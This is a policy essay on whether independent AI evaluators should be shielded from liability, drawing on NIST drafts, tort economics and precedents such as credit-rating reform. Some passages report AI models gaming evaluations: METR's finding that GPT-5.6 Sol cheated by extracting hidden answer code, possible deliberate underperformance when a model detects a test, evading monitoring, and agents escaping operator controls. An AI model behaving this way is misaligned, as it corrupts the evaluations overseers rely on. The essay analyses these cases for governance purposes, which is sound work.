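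Developers will influence the procedures no matter who writes them, because much of the expertise is inside their companies. Khan accepts that some of this influence is unavoidable, but wants a public body to publish the methods and have the final say, because defining a benchmark means deciding what counts as dangerous. If following the benchmark also barred victims' claims, developers would be helping to decide when victims could sue the evaluators those developers had hired.

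### What exists in late 2026

Most of the federal work comes from the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It was called the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation before President Trump ordered agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

NIST's most general guidance is a voluntary draft from January 2026 on automated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that a computer scores. NIST acknowledged in its announcement of the draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge".

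*Best Practice* (2026) is the closest thing to a manual for independent evaluators. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published it in July. It tells evaluators to define what they are measuring before they start, check whether models may have trained on the questions, compare automatic grading with human judgment, and record every change they make to a test. It also warns them about "saturated" tests, on which the best models all score too high to be told apart.

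But the manual covers only existing automated tests. It leaves out tests of AI agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, studies of how much a model helps people, and the interpretation of results. A threshold finding is an interpretation of results, so an evaluator could follow the whole manual and still have no guidance on whether to clear a model.

**Biological and chemical weapons.** The main question is uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with the model than with, for example, an internet search. On November 24, NIST published a draft on the subject, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), and asked for comments by February 22. An evaluator can learn from the draft but cannot yet claim to have followed an approved standard.

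In October, Scale AI released DualChem, a test of 600 chemistry questions that it developed with CAISSI. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the best of roughly 30 models got about 67% right. The test also showed that models usually answered even when they recognized that a question could have a harmful use. These results are useful evidence, but a score of 67% doesn't show whether a beginner could make a toxin with a model's help.

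**Cyberattacks.** CAISSI coordinates federal testing of models' cyber, chemical and biological capabilities (NIST, 2026). The White House announced on August 3 that it had finalized a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, but it had released neither the document nor the testing metrics, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). Both were still unreleased in September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). A safe harbor could not sensibly depend on a secret framework, because victims could not check whether the evaluator had followed it.

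Many cyber tests also use agents, which take a long series of steps on their own. Sayash Kapoor, who studies AI evaluation, told the Associated Press (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 2026) that there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world.

**Loss of control.** In October, NIST and two federal security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for incidents in which an agent gets around its operator's controls during training or evaluation. They include watching for unexpected activity and confirming containment before restarting the agent, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Lawyers could use these practices in a dispute over an accident like those in Irregular's tests. The practices cover how to handle a model that escapes during a test, but not how to measure whether it could escape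 after release.

Khan concludes that the field lacks agreed evaluation methods in all of these areas, as well as common audit standards and a pool of certified assessors. Building them will take years, and she worries that Congress will override state AI laws before the federal replacements can work. A safe harbor raises a similar timing problem. If Congress made compliance a complete defense in 2027, it would protect evaluators for following whatever procedures happened to exist then.

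The government may not be able to fill these gaps quickly. The Associated Press reported in November that CAISI had no permanent leader, had a budget of $10 million a year (about one-eighth of its British counterpart's), and had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. Khan suggests that the government could do the assessments itself because there are only about five frontier developers. That might make a safe harbor for private evaluators less urgent, but the center would have to be much larger.

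### What would "followed the procedure" prove?

METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows why compliance can prove less than it seems to. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR (2026) therefore calculated the time horizon in three ways. The last column of the table compares the results with a hypothetical threshold of 50 hours, at which a developer would have to add safeguards.

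| How the evaluator counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Against a 50-hour threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure, which is METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Below |
| Not at all, by discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Above |
| As success | More than 270 hours | None given | Above |

Suppose an approved procedure adopted METR's standard method. An evaluator that followed it would report 11.3 hours and clear the model, with even the top of the confidence interval below the threshold. If a statute made compliance conclusive, victims could not challenge that clearance, even though METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

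Compliance would show that the evaluator ran the right tasks and scored them by the agreed rule, but not that the model was below the threshold, because the confidence interval does not account for the choice of scoring rule. No single rule is right for every purpose. Cheating is poor evidence that a model can do a week of honest research, but digging out hidden code shows some of the skill needed to break into a computer system.

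Two evaluators could also apply the same rule and get different results. Each would first have to detect the cheating, and METR said its measurement depended heavily on detection. METR also believes the wording of prompts and tasks can change how often a model cheats.

METR said it did not believe GPT-5.6 Sol met OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this partly on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This judgment was reasonable but went beyond the standard method, so a safe harbor limited to approved steps might not have covered it. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post. METR said the review was for confidential information and did not change its conclusions, but it warned the public not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

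Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. METR noticed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, which reasoned about the evaluation environment, but did not report how much this affected the results. OpenAI and Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) found that awareness of being evaluated made earlier models take fewer covert actions. That experiment tested misconduct rather than skill, but a model that recognizes a capability test might also underperform on purpose.

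METR argues that ordinary pre-release testing cannot establish whether models are learning to evade monitoring, because finding that out requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. An approved procedure would therefore have to give evaluators that access or specify what they may conclude without it.

### Custom and regulation in an ordinary lawsuit

Without a special statute, following the usual practice helps a defendant but does not guarantee a win. The classic case is *The T. J. Hooper* (Hand, 1932). In March 1928, two tugs towing coal barges from Norfolk to New York met a gale off New Jersey, and each lost a barge. According to Hand, the trial judge blamed the losses on the tugs' lack of radio receivers, which would have brought storm warnings in time to take shelter.

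The trial judge found that almost all coastal tugs used radio, according to CaseBriefsCo's *The T.J. Hooper*. Judge Learned Hand, writing for the appeals court, disagreed with that finding but still held the tugs liable. He wrote that some tugs had radios, which was enough to show that those without them were too slack. Common practice is usually reasonable, he explained, but it is never the final measure because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" (reprinted in Whitney's *Economics 319*, a set of college course pages). Go Syfert's *The Tj Hooper* shows that courts were still quoting the opinion in 1999 and 2000.

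Under the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, compliance with custom or regulation is evidence of care, but a jury may still find that a reasonable person would have done more. An evaluator that followed every published practice could therefore lose if the jury decided that a careful evaluator would have retested after a close score.

Courts have traditionally been more lenient with doctors, usually defining reasonable care by customary medical practice. Evaluators might ask for the same treatment, but the argument would be difficult to make while their field has so few customs.

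If a statute makes compliance conclusive, the court asks only whether the defendant did what the procedure required, not whether it should have done more. A judge can often tell that from the documents. If a 1920 law had said that any tug with certain equipment was fit for sea, and had not listed radios, the tugs' owner would have won, because the legislature would have settled what equipment was enough eight years before the storm.

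Victims could not easily sue the government for approving a bad procedure, because federal law generally protects it from claims over policy judgments. Khan raises the same issue about OpenAI's proposal, which rejects "blanket safe harbors" but leaves open whether compliance would provide a safe harbor or just evidence of due care.

### Stale procedures or vague ones?

Tests of AI go out of date quickly. METR's 270-hour estimate was well beyond the range that its tasks can measure reliably. Developers can also train models on a published test, which is why Scale withheld DualChem's data, according to FedScoop. Naming a public test in a regulation would give developers more reason to train on it. NIST began a program in July that tests models on data they have not seen, but it will start with models that work with images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

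Agencies will struggle to keep up. NIST allowed 60 days for comments on its January draft and 90 days on its November draft, and both were only first drafts of voluntary guidance.

A vague procedure does not go out of date, but it may fail to protect evaluators. Suppose a statute protects evaluators who follow "best practices", and the 40 toxin victims sue. Their expert testifies that best practice required the newer biology test and a retest. The evaluator's expert replies that many careful evaluators still used the old test. The judge cannot resolve this from the documents, so the evaluator pays for the long lawsuit that the statute was meant to prevent. The victims may also recover less, because a small evaluator could spend much of its money on lawyers.

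If following the required procedure conclusively protects an evaluator from liability, an outdated procedure is a more serious problem than a vague one. An outdated procedure takes away the claims of people who had no part in choosing it, whereas a vague one leaves everyone roughly where they would be under ordinary negligence law.

Lawmakers can reduce both risks by approving a process instead of a named test, as DHS could under the SAFETY Act. The International Network's advice to define the measurement in advance and record every change is specific enough for a judge to check whether an evaluator followed it, and it should stay useful longer than any benchmark. The METR result suggests also requiring evaluators to report the score under each reasonable treatment of cheating, and to call the finding inconclusive if the scores fall on both sides of the threshold. The protection should then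 cover inconclusive findings too, or evaluators will feel pressure to pick one score. Where a regulation does name a test, approval of that test could expire after a year unless the agency renews it.

The protection could also be limited to claims about what the approved procedure covers. An evaluator that followed approved containment practices would be protected from a claim that it let a model escape, and one that used an approved scoring rule would be protected from a claim that it should have used another. Victims could still argue that the score did not justify clearing the model. Evaluators would remain exposed to liability for their most important judgment, but nobody has yet approved a method for making it.

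## Does immunity make evaluators less careful?

An approved procedure can list the steps an evaluator should take, but the evaluator also needs a reason to take them when they are expensive. The main objection to immunity is that it removes one such reason.

### The objection

According to the economics of tort law, a company that must pay for the harm it causes will buy any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents on average. If the company never has to pay, it will save the money and leave the risk to other people.

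Suppose an evaluator is about to clear a model, and the clearance has a 3% chance of being wrong. A $2 million retest would cut that chance to 1%. If a wrongful clearance would cause $1 billion in harm, the retest would prevent an average of $20 million in harm, ten times its cost. An evaluator that had to pay for all the harm would run the retest. Since the developer would pay the same fee either way, an immune evaluator would save $2 million by skipping it.

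Steven Shavell formalizes this argument in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). If x is the cost of care, p(x) the chance of an accident at that level of care, and L the loss, the best level of care minimizes x + p(x)L. The retest costs $2 million and lowers the chance of a $1 billion loss from 3% to 1%, so the total is $12 million with the retest and $30 million without it. Immunity removes p(x)L from the evaluator's calculation, so the evaluator compares spending $2 million with spending nothing.

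Critics of private AI oversight have made a similar argument about evaluators. Keller Scholl's *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* compares independent verification organizations to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and if an employee thought a package did not deserve the top rating, the bank could go to a more compliant agency. The penalties came years later and never threatened an agency's survival, whereas refusing the work would have lost it customers immediately. Anton Leicht's *Don't Outsource AI Governance Just Yet*, in The Dispatch, draws the same comparison and adds that private oversight mostly punishes companies after harm has occurred.

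Scholl's target is weak penalties, not immunity. But immunity would remove one of the few penalties an IVO faces.

### The judgment-proof problem

The objection assumes that liability would have made the evaluator careful. For a small evaluator, it often would not.

Lawyers call a defendant "judgment-proof" if it cannot pay the full amount it owes. Shavell gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 in harm. That person will treat the accident as a $30,000 loss, because a court cannot collect more.

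An evaluator with $10 million in assets would also skip the retest, even though every victim could sue. The retest makes a ruinous judgment two percentage points less likely, which is worth $200,000, a tenth of the retest's $2 million cost. Liability alone would justify the retest only for an evaluator with at least $100 million at stake, because 2% of that is $2 million.

That calculation assumes strict liability, under which an evaluator pays for any wrongful clearance, however careful it was. The usual rule for professionals is negligence, which gives evaluators a stronger incentive to retest. If the law treats the retest as part of reasonable care, an evaluator that runs it owes nothing even if the clearance is wrong. The retest then removes the entire 3% risk of a judgment, which lowers the break-even point to about $67 million.

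| What the evaluator could lose | Value of the retest to it under strict liability | Value of the retest to it under negligence | Would it pay $2 million for the retest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (immune) | $0 | $0 | No |
| $10 million | $200,000 | $300,000 | No |
| $67 million | $1.3 million | $2 million | Only under negligence, and only just |
| $100 million | $2 million | $3 million | Yes, though only just under strict liability |
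| $1 billion | $20 million | $30 million | Yes |

Immunity therefore leaves every evaluator with as little to lose as one with no assets. This changes little for a nonprofit with $10 million, which had too little at stake to begin with, but a lot for an accounting firm or insurer with $500 million, which would have run the retest to protect itself. The objection is strongest against a statute that gives large, well-funded evaluators the same immunity as small ones.

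The example also overstates how well liability works, because it assumes that every wrongful clearance ends in disaster and that the victims always win. If only one wrongful clearance in ten led to the $1 billion harm, the retest would prevent $2 million in expected harm and would barely be worth running. Under strict liability, an evaluator would then run it only with $1 billion at stake. Victims would also have to prove a duty of care and causation, which further lowers what the evaluator can expect to pay.

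The staff of a nonprofit evaluator, however, may care far more about keeping it open than its bank balance suggests. If they would give up $100 million to avoid bankruptcy, they would run the retest. People who chose the work because they worry about AI might plausibly care that much, but lawmakers could not count on it once licenses attract ordinary businesses.

### Could insurance put more money at stake?

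A law could require evaluators to insure themselves. Few would buy full coverage voluntarily, because most of the premium would pay for losses they would never bear. In Shavell's example, seven-tenths of the premium covers the $70,000 that the person could not have paid. If an evaluator with $10 million in assets bought $1 billion of coverage, 99% of its premium would cover losses it could not pay itself. At a 3% risk of a $1 billion loss, a fair premium would be $30 million, three times the evaluator's assets.

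A smaller insurance requirement could still work. Under strict liability, a fair premium for $100 million of coverage would be $3 million without the retest and $1 million with it. The $2 million saving would just cover the cost of the retest, provided that the insurer lowered the premium for evaluators who did it.

If the insurer cannot tell how careful an evaluator is, compulsory insurance can make the evaluator less careful. The premium stays the same whatever the evaluator does, and the evaluator no longer risks its own assets. An insurer could easily check whether a retest took place, but it would have much more trouble judging whether staff tried hard enough to get a model to perform a dangerous task, or stopped when the result suited the client.

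A more optimistic blog post by the Institute for Law & AI points to car insurers, which profit from reducing accidents and use driver training and in-car monitoring to do so. But car insurers learn from a huge number of accidents every year. Nobody has a comparable record of wrongful clearances, so an insurer would have to guess both the 3% and the 1%.

Insurance also depends on the liability that immunity would remove. Weil and Arnold (2025) told California's working group on frontier AI that insurance probably will not work without liability. They were writing about AI companies, but the same applies to evaluators. An evaluator that cannot lose a lawsuit has almost nothing to insure, so no insurer would ask about its retests. A cap on damages would still give insurers a reason to ask, because the evaluator would need coverage up to the cap.

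### Does liability drive evaluators away?

Supporters of immunity can cite Brundage and colleagues' prediction that some auditors will turn down the highest-risk systems. The example supports that prediction. An evaluator that charges $200,000 and has $10 million to lose faces an expected loss of $300,000 if it clears the model without the retest, so it should turn the job down. Its fee would not cover a $2 million retest either.

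An evaluator with only $1 million faces an expected loss of $30,000 on the same job and could profitably accept it. The judgment-proof problem therefore leads some companies to take on too much risky work, as Shavell points out, while others with more to lose stay away. Liability could push the most dangerous models toward the evaluators least able to pay for a mistake.

Requiring every evaluator to have substantial assets or insurance would prevent that, but it could exclude competent small organizations. For example, a laboratory with six biologists may run the best toxin test in the country but never have $100 million. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, identifies this kind of exclusion as the main drawback of such requirements.

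Liability might also make evaluators overcautious. If an evaluator could owe far more for a wrongful clearance than for a false alarm, it would have reason to report a model as over the threshold when it was unsure. Under the FRONTIER Act, a 45-day suspension could cost a very large developer about $208 million in revenue. If fear of lawsuits led an evaluator to flag one more safe model in every ten, the expected cost would be about $21 million per evaluation, as much as the retest saves.

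Under a negligence rule, an evaluator that takes reasonable care is not liable and gains nothing from further caution, so the rule should limit overcaution. But it works well only if evaluators know what counts as reasonable care. That is a good reason to protect evaluators that follow a clear procedure, but not those that skip a required retest.

### Reputation, when the developer chooses and pays

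Evaluators who care about their reputations may be careful without the threat of a lawsuit. Brundage and colleagues argue that outside assessors have better incentives than developers, provided conflicts of interest are managed well, because the assessors' reputations rest entirely on accurate assessment.

Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, relies on the same idea in his defense of the FRONTIER Act. He expects verifiers to be rewarded for excellent track records, because no developer wants one with "a reputation for being slow or incompetent", or one that charges more. But a verifier can work faster and charge less by skipping retests, and the developers King describes would reward that too, unless they also wanted to hear unfavorable findings about their own models.

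Reputation works best to keep evaluators careful when the people who choose the evaluator would suffer from its mistakes. A home buyer, for example, wants a strict fire inspector. Scholl doubts that AI customers would always want a strict evaluator, because much of the harm would fall on other people and some buyers may prefer a model with fewer restrictions.

The retest example leaves out the cost of losing a developer that can choose another evaluator. Suppose a developer's business is worth $10 million in future profit to its evaluator, and a strict report would make the developer 20 percentage points more likely to switch. Strictness would then cost the evaluator $2 million in expected profit on top of the $2 million retest. Under strict liability, the evaluator would need $200 million at stake, not $100 million, to do the right thing. The pressure to be lenient grows if the law also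 gives developers legal benefits for a favorable report. According to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Connecticut's 2026 AI law created a pilot program under which certification by a state-approved IVO would help a company in court without fully shielding it from liability.

The market may also be too small for reputation to matter. If only about five developers have to hire an IVO, an IVO that loses one client may lose a large share of its income. But most of its mistakes will never become public, because a wrongful clearance usually comes to light only if someone misuses the model or another evaluator tests it.

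Under the text published by the U.S. House of Representatives, each very large developer would hire its own IVO. The FRONTIER Act forbids developers from basing an annual auditor's pay on the results, but a developer could still replace a strict auditor the next year. The Act would also have the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, report every year on whether IVOs are independent of the AI industry. Those reports might lead Congress to change the law, but they would not penalize a lenient IVO.

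Two changes would address the problem more directly:

- **Assign evaluators to developers.** Scholl notes that lawmakers considered random assignment for rating agencies. He objects that it would destroy the competition that is supposed to improve testing. An agency could answer part of that objection by assigning more work to evaluators whose findings hold up when others repeat them.
- **Let insurers choose.** AI Frontiers proposes mandatory liability insurance in place of the IVO system, so that insurers would risk their own money on their assessments of developers. An insurer that hired an evaluator would want to hear about a close score before it sold a policy.

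Neither change requires anyone to be able to sue the evaluator, although the second requires victims to be able to sue the developer.

### Would losing a license be enough?

Fathom emphasizes that the FRONTIER Act would let the government revoke a verifier's license when its work "does not hold up in the field". King calls this a stark incentive, since a verifier must do rigorous work or lose its business.

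A license is worth only the future profit it brings. If it would earn an IVO $3 million a year for ten years, losing it would cost at most $30 million. The retest lowers the chance of that loss by two percentage points, which is worth at most $600,000. That is a stronger incentive than liability gives an evaluator with $10 million in assets, but it is still well short of $2 million. An IVO that plans to leave the business next year would lose almost nothing if its license were revoked.

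Revocation may also be unlikely. If three IVOs serve five developers, closing one would leave some developers without the verifier the law requires. Scholl reports that governments deliberately avoided putting large accounting firms out of business because they worried about leaving too few.

The FRONTIER Act's regulator could also be weak. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the bill, points out that the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the official in charge without Senate confirmation or a fixed term, and that the bill provides no money for the office. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists the office's duties, including writing rules on conflicts of interest, licensing and minimum requirements for assessments. An understaffed office would struggle to do all this and check the verifiers' work.

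The threat could be more credible because one provision would let the Under Secretary order another assessment of a developer at any time to reproduce or validate earlier findings. If officials used this power routinely, they could discover a wrongful clearance before anyone was hurt. The other penalties discussed so far mostly depend on a disaster to reveal the mistake.

The threat of revocation can discourage evaluators from admitting errors, and aviation offers a way to prevent this. *Congress moves at tech pace* explains that people in aviation who promptly report a near-miss are almost never disciplined. Giving evaluators similar immunity when they correct a clearance before it causes harm would probably make the public safer, because officials could act on the correction.

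### Fines for skipped steps

A fine imposed after a disaster has the same weakness as a lawsuit, because the government cannot collect more than the evaluator has. A fine for skipping a required step can be much smaller. Suppose a retest costs $2 million, and officials inspect one evaluation in four and charge $8 million for a missing retest. An evaluator that skips the retest then expects to lose $2 million in fines, as much as it saves. An evaluator with only $10 million could pay the fine.

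Fines of this kind depend on officials knowing which steps matter, a point Shavell makes about safety regulation in general. US agencies have not yet approved a procedure for threshold findings, so an inspector could enforce only what the evaluator had promised in its own plan. The fines must also be large enough. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, note that California's SB 53 limits penalties against developers to $1 million. If the same limit applied to evaluators, an evaluator would save money by skipping a $2 million retest even if it were certain to be caught.

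The government could use payments instead of fines. *Both eyes open* (2023) models a market in which private regulators check AI companies. Paying the regulators unless they failed to detect unsafe behavior kept the market healthy, but paying them only for catching unsafe behavior destabilized it. The model also requires vigilant government oversight. In the retest example, though, a payment that the evaluator lost only after a wrongful clearance would have to be $100 million. Requiring the developer to pay for any retest the evaluator considers necessary would cost $2 million and remove the evaluator's financial reason to skip it.

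Criminal penalties can deter people who have no money. Prison would be a serious threat to a scientist who faked a result, but few lawmakers would want to use it to punish an honest mistake.

### Immunity that still allows suits for gross negligence

One compromise is to let victims sue only for gross negligence. Its effect on the retest depends on whether a jury would call skipping it gross negligence. Suppose there is a 50% chance that it would. Skipping the retest then creates a 1.5% chance of a judgment instead of 3%, and the break-even point rises from $67 million to about $133 million. An evaluator with $100 million would run the retest under ordinary negligence but skip it under this rule.

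Under the FRONTIER Act's willful misconduct standard, the chance of being held liable for skipping the retest would be close to zero unless the evaluator skipped it to hide something. Without that motive, the threat of liability would not make the retest worthwhile, however large the evaluator's assets.

Lawmakers could reduce the loss of care by listing the steps whose omission counts as gross negligence. If the list included a retest after any close score, the break-even point would return to $67 million, and a jury would be unlikely to find an evaluator that followed the list grossly negligent.

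An exception to immunity for gross negligence works less well against pressure from the developer. An evaluator that wants to please a client can choose slightly easier questions, spend less time rephrasing a failed prompt or stop testing when the budget runs out. A victim would struggle to prove that any of these choices was an extreme departure from reasonable care. In states such as Texas, where gross negligence requires actual knowledge of the risk, the evaluator would also be safer from liability if it avoided questions with unwelcome answers.

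### Who would compensate the victims?

Even if immunity did not change how evaluators behave, it would still reduce the compensation victims could collect, by an amount that depends on the evaluator's assets. Without immunity, victims who lost $1 billion could collect at most 1% of that from an evaluator with $10 million and at most half from a firm with $500 million. They may also have a claim against the developer.

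A compensation fund can pay victims without making the evaluator pay. Three US programs combine some protection from lawsuits with a source of compensation.

| Program | Who pays? | What must a victim show? | Main limits on payment | Can the victim still sue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, created in 1986 | Vaccine makers, through a tax of 75 cents for each disease a dose prevents | That the vaccine caused the injury, which the program presumes for listed injuries | $250,000 for pain and suffering, and $250,000 for a death | Yes, after first using the program, but not over the vaccine's design |
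| Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program, under the PREP Act | Taxpayers | That the countermeasure directly caused a serious injury | Nothing for pain and suffering, and only part of lost income | Only for willful misconduct |
| Price-Anderson Act, passed in 1957 for nuclear accidents | Reactor operators | Harm and causation, and usually not fault after a major accident | About $16 billion in total | Yes, and the operators' insurance and shared pool pay the judgment |

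The vaccine program is the most generous to ordinary claimants. Judges called special masters hear the cases, and the program usually pays the claimants' lawyers. It has awarded more than $5 billion. But its list of presumed injuries is based on experience with millions of doses of known products. An AI fund could not draw up such a list for attacks that have never happened, so someone would have to decide whether a model helped the attacker.

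Adding a compensation program like the countermeasures program to the FRONTIER Act would help victims of a wrongful clearance less than one might expect. Officials decide the countermeasures claims, no court can review their decisions, and victims normally have one year from receiving the product to apply. The program has rejected most of the COVID-19 claims it has decided.

Price-Anderson fits AI best because it covers rare, enormous accidents in an industry with few operators. Each reactor site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator contributes up to about $158 million per reactor. The coverage also protects suppliers and contractors, and an evaluator would be in their position. Operators give up most of their defenses only after regulators declare an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", which they did not do after the Three Mile Island accident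 in 1979. Insurers still paid about $71 million in claims and costs.

If five developers shared a $1 billion loss equally, each would owe $200 million. That is 4% of the minimum 36-month revenue for a very large developer under the FRONTIER Act. A proposal published by Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would similarly make AI companies share liability for one another's catastrophes. It argues that they would then monitor each other and might form mutual insurers, as many of the largest US law firms have done. A developer that might have to pay for a rival's wrongful clearance would have a reason to complain about that rival's lenient evaluator. A flat tax like the one on vaccines would give it no such reason, because the developer would pay the same whoever evaluated the models.

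A fund can also leave liability in place. Shavell describes public funds in New York and New Jersey that paid people injured in car accidents when the driver at fault could not. A similar AI fund would pay whatever the evaluator and developer could not. Lawmakers could combine it with a cap on liability for ordinary carelessness. An evaluator would then pay the first $5 million through required insurance, and the fund would pay the rest. If the evaluator had been grossly negligent, the fund could recover everything the evaluator had.

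## What happened when other reviewers gained or lost immunity?

In theory, an evaluator that nobody can sue will take less care, but the theory cannot predict how much less. Nobody has measured this for AI evaluators. But legislatures have raised or lowered the liability of other professionals, and researchers have compared those professionals' work before and after. The results suggest that liability changes how these professionals work, though it is much less clear whether liability prevents mistakes.

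How far each case applies to AI depends on how often mistakes are discovered, who pays, and how much harm one mistake can do.

| Who makes the judgment? | When does a missed problem come to light? | Who pays for the work? | How much harm can one mistake do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors on a peer review committee | Sometimes, after patients are hurt or a colleague complains | The hospital, or nobody | Injuries to one doctor's patients |
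| Credit rating agency | Usually, when a highly rated borrower defaults | Usually the borrower | Investors' losses, or a financial crisis if many ratings are wrong together |
| Financial auditor | Often, when a company fails or corrects its accounts | The company | Investors' losses, sometimes in the billions |
| Doctor treating a patient | Seldom, because few injured patients sue | An insurer, the patient or the government | Usually one death or injury |
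| AI evaluator | Rarely, unless someone misuses the model or another evaluator tests it | Usually the developer | Possibly thousands of deaths |

Rating agencies and auditors are the closest matches to AI evaluators because the company they judge usually pays them. Doctors are a poorer match, but researchers have much better data on them.

### Peer reviewers are immune, but hospitals report few doctors

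Hospitals use committees of doctors to decide whether a colleague may keep treating patients there. In the 1980s Timothy Patrick, an Oregon surgeon, won an antitrust verdict against doctors who had tried to end his right to work at the local hospital. Congress worried that the threat of such damages discouraged doctors from reviewing each other, and passed the Health Care Quality Improvement Act in 1986. Under the act, reviewers do not owe damages for disciplining a doctor if they

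- reasonably believed that they were furthering quality health care;
- made a reasonable effort to obtain the facts;
- gave the doctor adequate notice and a hearing, or followed another procedure that was fair in the circumstances; and
- reasonably believed that the facts justified the action.

Courts presume that the reviewers met all four conditions unless the doctor shows that they probably did not. A doctor who sues and loses must pay the reviewers' legal costs if the claim was frivolous, unreasonable, without foundation or in bad faith. The act does not bar civil rights claims or patients' lawsuits over negligent care.

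Immunity therefore protects peer reviewers mainly from lawsuits by the people they judge. A similar rule for AI evaluators would protect them when a developer sues over a false alarm, a suit that the FRONTIER Act's immunity does not cover.

The presumption helps reviewers win, but not always quickly. In 1998 a Dallas hospital restricted the cardiologist Lawrence Poliner after he missed a blocked artery. A jury awarded him more than $360 million, which the trial judge cut to tens of millions. A federal appeals court reversed the judgment in 2008, holding that the reviewers could reasonably have believed that he endangered patients and that their motives did not matter. An evaluator with $10 million in assets might go bankrupt before winning a case that took ten years.

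The act does not seem to have led hospitals to discipline many doctors. Hospitals must report any restriction of a doctor's privileges that lasts more than 30 days to a federal database, and a hospital that fails to report can lose its immunity for three years. Before the database opened in 1990, the federal government expected about 5,000 hospital reports a year. In 2009 Public Citizen, an advocacy group, calculated that hospitals had filed about 650 a year, and that nearly half of hospitals had never filed a report. In 1999 Susan Scheutzow compared the states and found no sign that hospitals reported more doctors where state law gave peer review stronger protection.

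These figures suggest that protecting reviewers from lawsuits is not enough if their institution has other reasons to be lenient. A busy surgeon brings in income for a hospital, much as a developer does for an evaluator. The figures do not show how many dangerous doctors hospitals missed, because a hospital may deal with a problem through training or impose a restriction just short of the limit.

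Misuse is even harder to measure. Some doctors complain of "sham peer review", in which competitors or administrators use the process to remove a colleague they dislike. Hospitals keep the records confidential, and the presumption defeats many lawsuits that might have exposed the facts. Lawmakers who protect evaluators who raise false alarms could face the same problem if an evaluator also worked for a developer's rival.

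### Rating agencies issued more warnings after liability rose

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Before 2010, they usually defended their ratings as opinions protected by the First Amendment. Investors therefore had to prove that an agency knew its rating was false or recklessly disregarded its accuracy, which kept most lawsuits from reaching trial. A Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule also shielded the agencies from liability as experts when a company included their ratings in its official bond offering documents.

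In 2007 and 2008, large numbers of highly rated mortgage-based securities defaulted. Congress responded in July 2010 with the Dodd-Frank Act, which exposed credit rating agencies to more liability. Investors could now sue by alleging that an agency had knowingly or recklessly failed to conduct a reasonable investigation of a security. The act also repealed the rule that had shielded the agencies from liability as experts, and it let the SEC suspend an agency from rating a class of securities if the agency's ratings were inaccurate.

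When Congress repealed their exemption from liability, credit rating agencies immediately refused to let companies use their ratings in offering documents. The market for loan-backed securities froze, and the SEC suspended the change for those securities. AI evaluators could likewise refuse to let developers quote their findings if a statute made them liable whenever a developer did so.

Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, studied 26,625 rating announcements for US corporate bonds from January 2006 to May 2012, about 8,000 of them made after the act passed. After adjusting for each company's finances, they found that the odds of a junk rating (one below investment grade) were 1.19 times as high after the act. The odds of a "false warning", meaning a junk rating on a bond that did not default within a year, were 1.84 times as high.

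Without the adjustments, the share of false warnings fell from 44.8% of announcements to 39.2%. The economy was recovering and companies had less debt, so Dimitrov and colleagues argue that ratings should have improved more than they did. The result therefore depends on how well their model accounts for the recovery. Their definition of a false warning is also very broad, because most junk bonds don't default in any given year. A rating agency that correctly estimated a 5% chance of default would give a false warning 95% of the time. Dimitrov and colleagues got similar results when they allowed two years for a default and when they counted only lower grades of junk.

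Investors' reactions are better evidence that the ratings became less useful. Bond prices fell by an average of 1.02% around a downgrade before the act and 0.65% after it. Stock prices fell by 2.46% before and 1.25% after, although the evidence for that difference was weaker. Investors seem to have taken downgrades less seriously, perhaps because they knew that the agencies were protecting themselves. But the agencies also changed ratings in smaller steps after the act, which could explain part of the smaller reaction.

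The act applied to every agency at the same time, so Dimitrov and colleagues had no unaffected group and compared industries instead. In industries where Fitch, the third-largest agency, had a small market share, Moody's and Standard & Poor's had more future business to protect. In those industries, the odds of a false warning were about eight times as high after the act as before, compared with 1.35 times elsewhere. Ratings also became stricter after the 2001 recession, but not especially in the industries where Fitch had a small share. These tests make it less likely that the recovery alone explains the results.

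The study also had a more basic limit. No company in the sample defaulted within a year of an investment-grade rating, before or after the act, so the study could measure the drawbacks of extra liability but not its main intended benefit, which was fewer missed defaults, the rating agencies' version of wrongful clearances. It also left out mortgage-based securities, where the disastrous mistakes had occurred.

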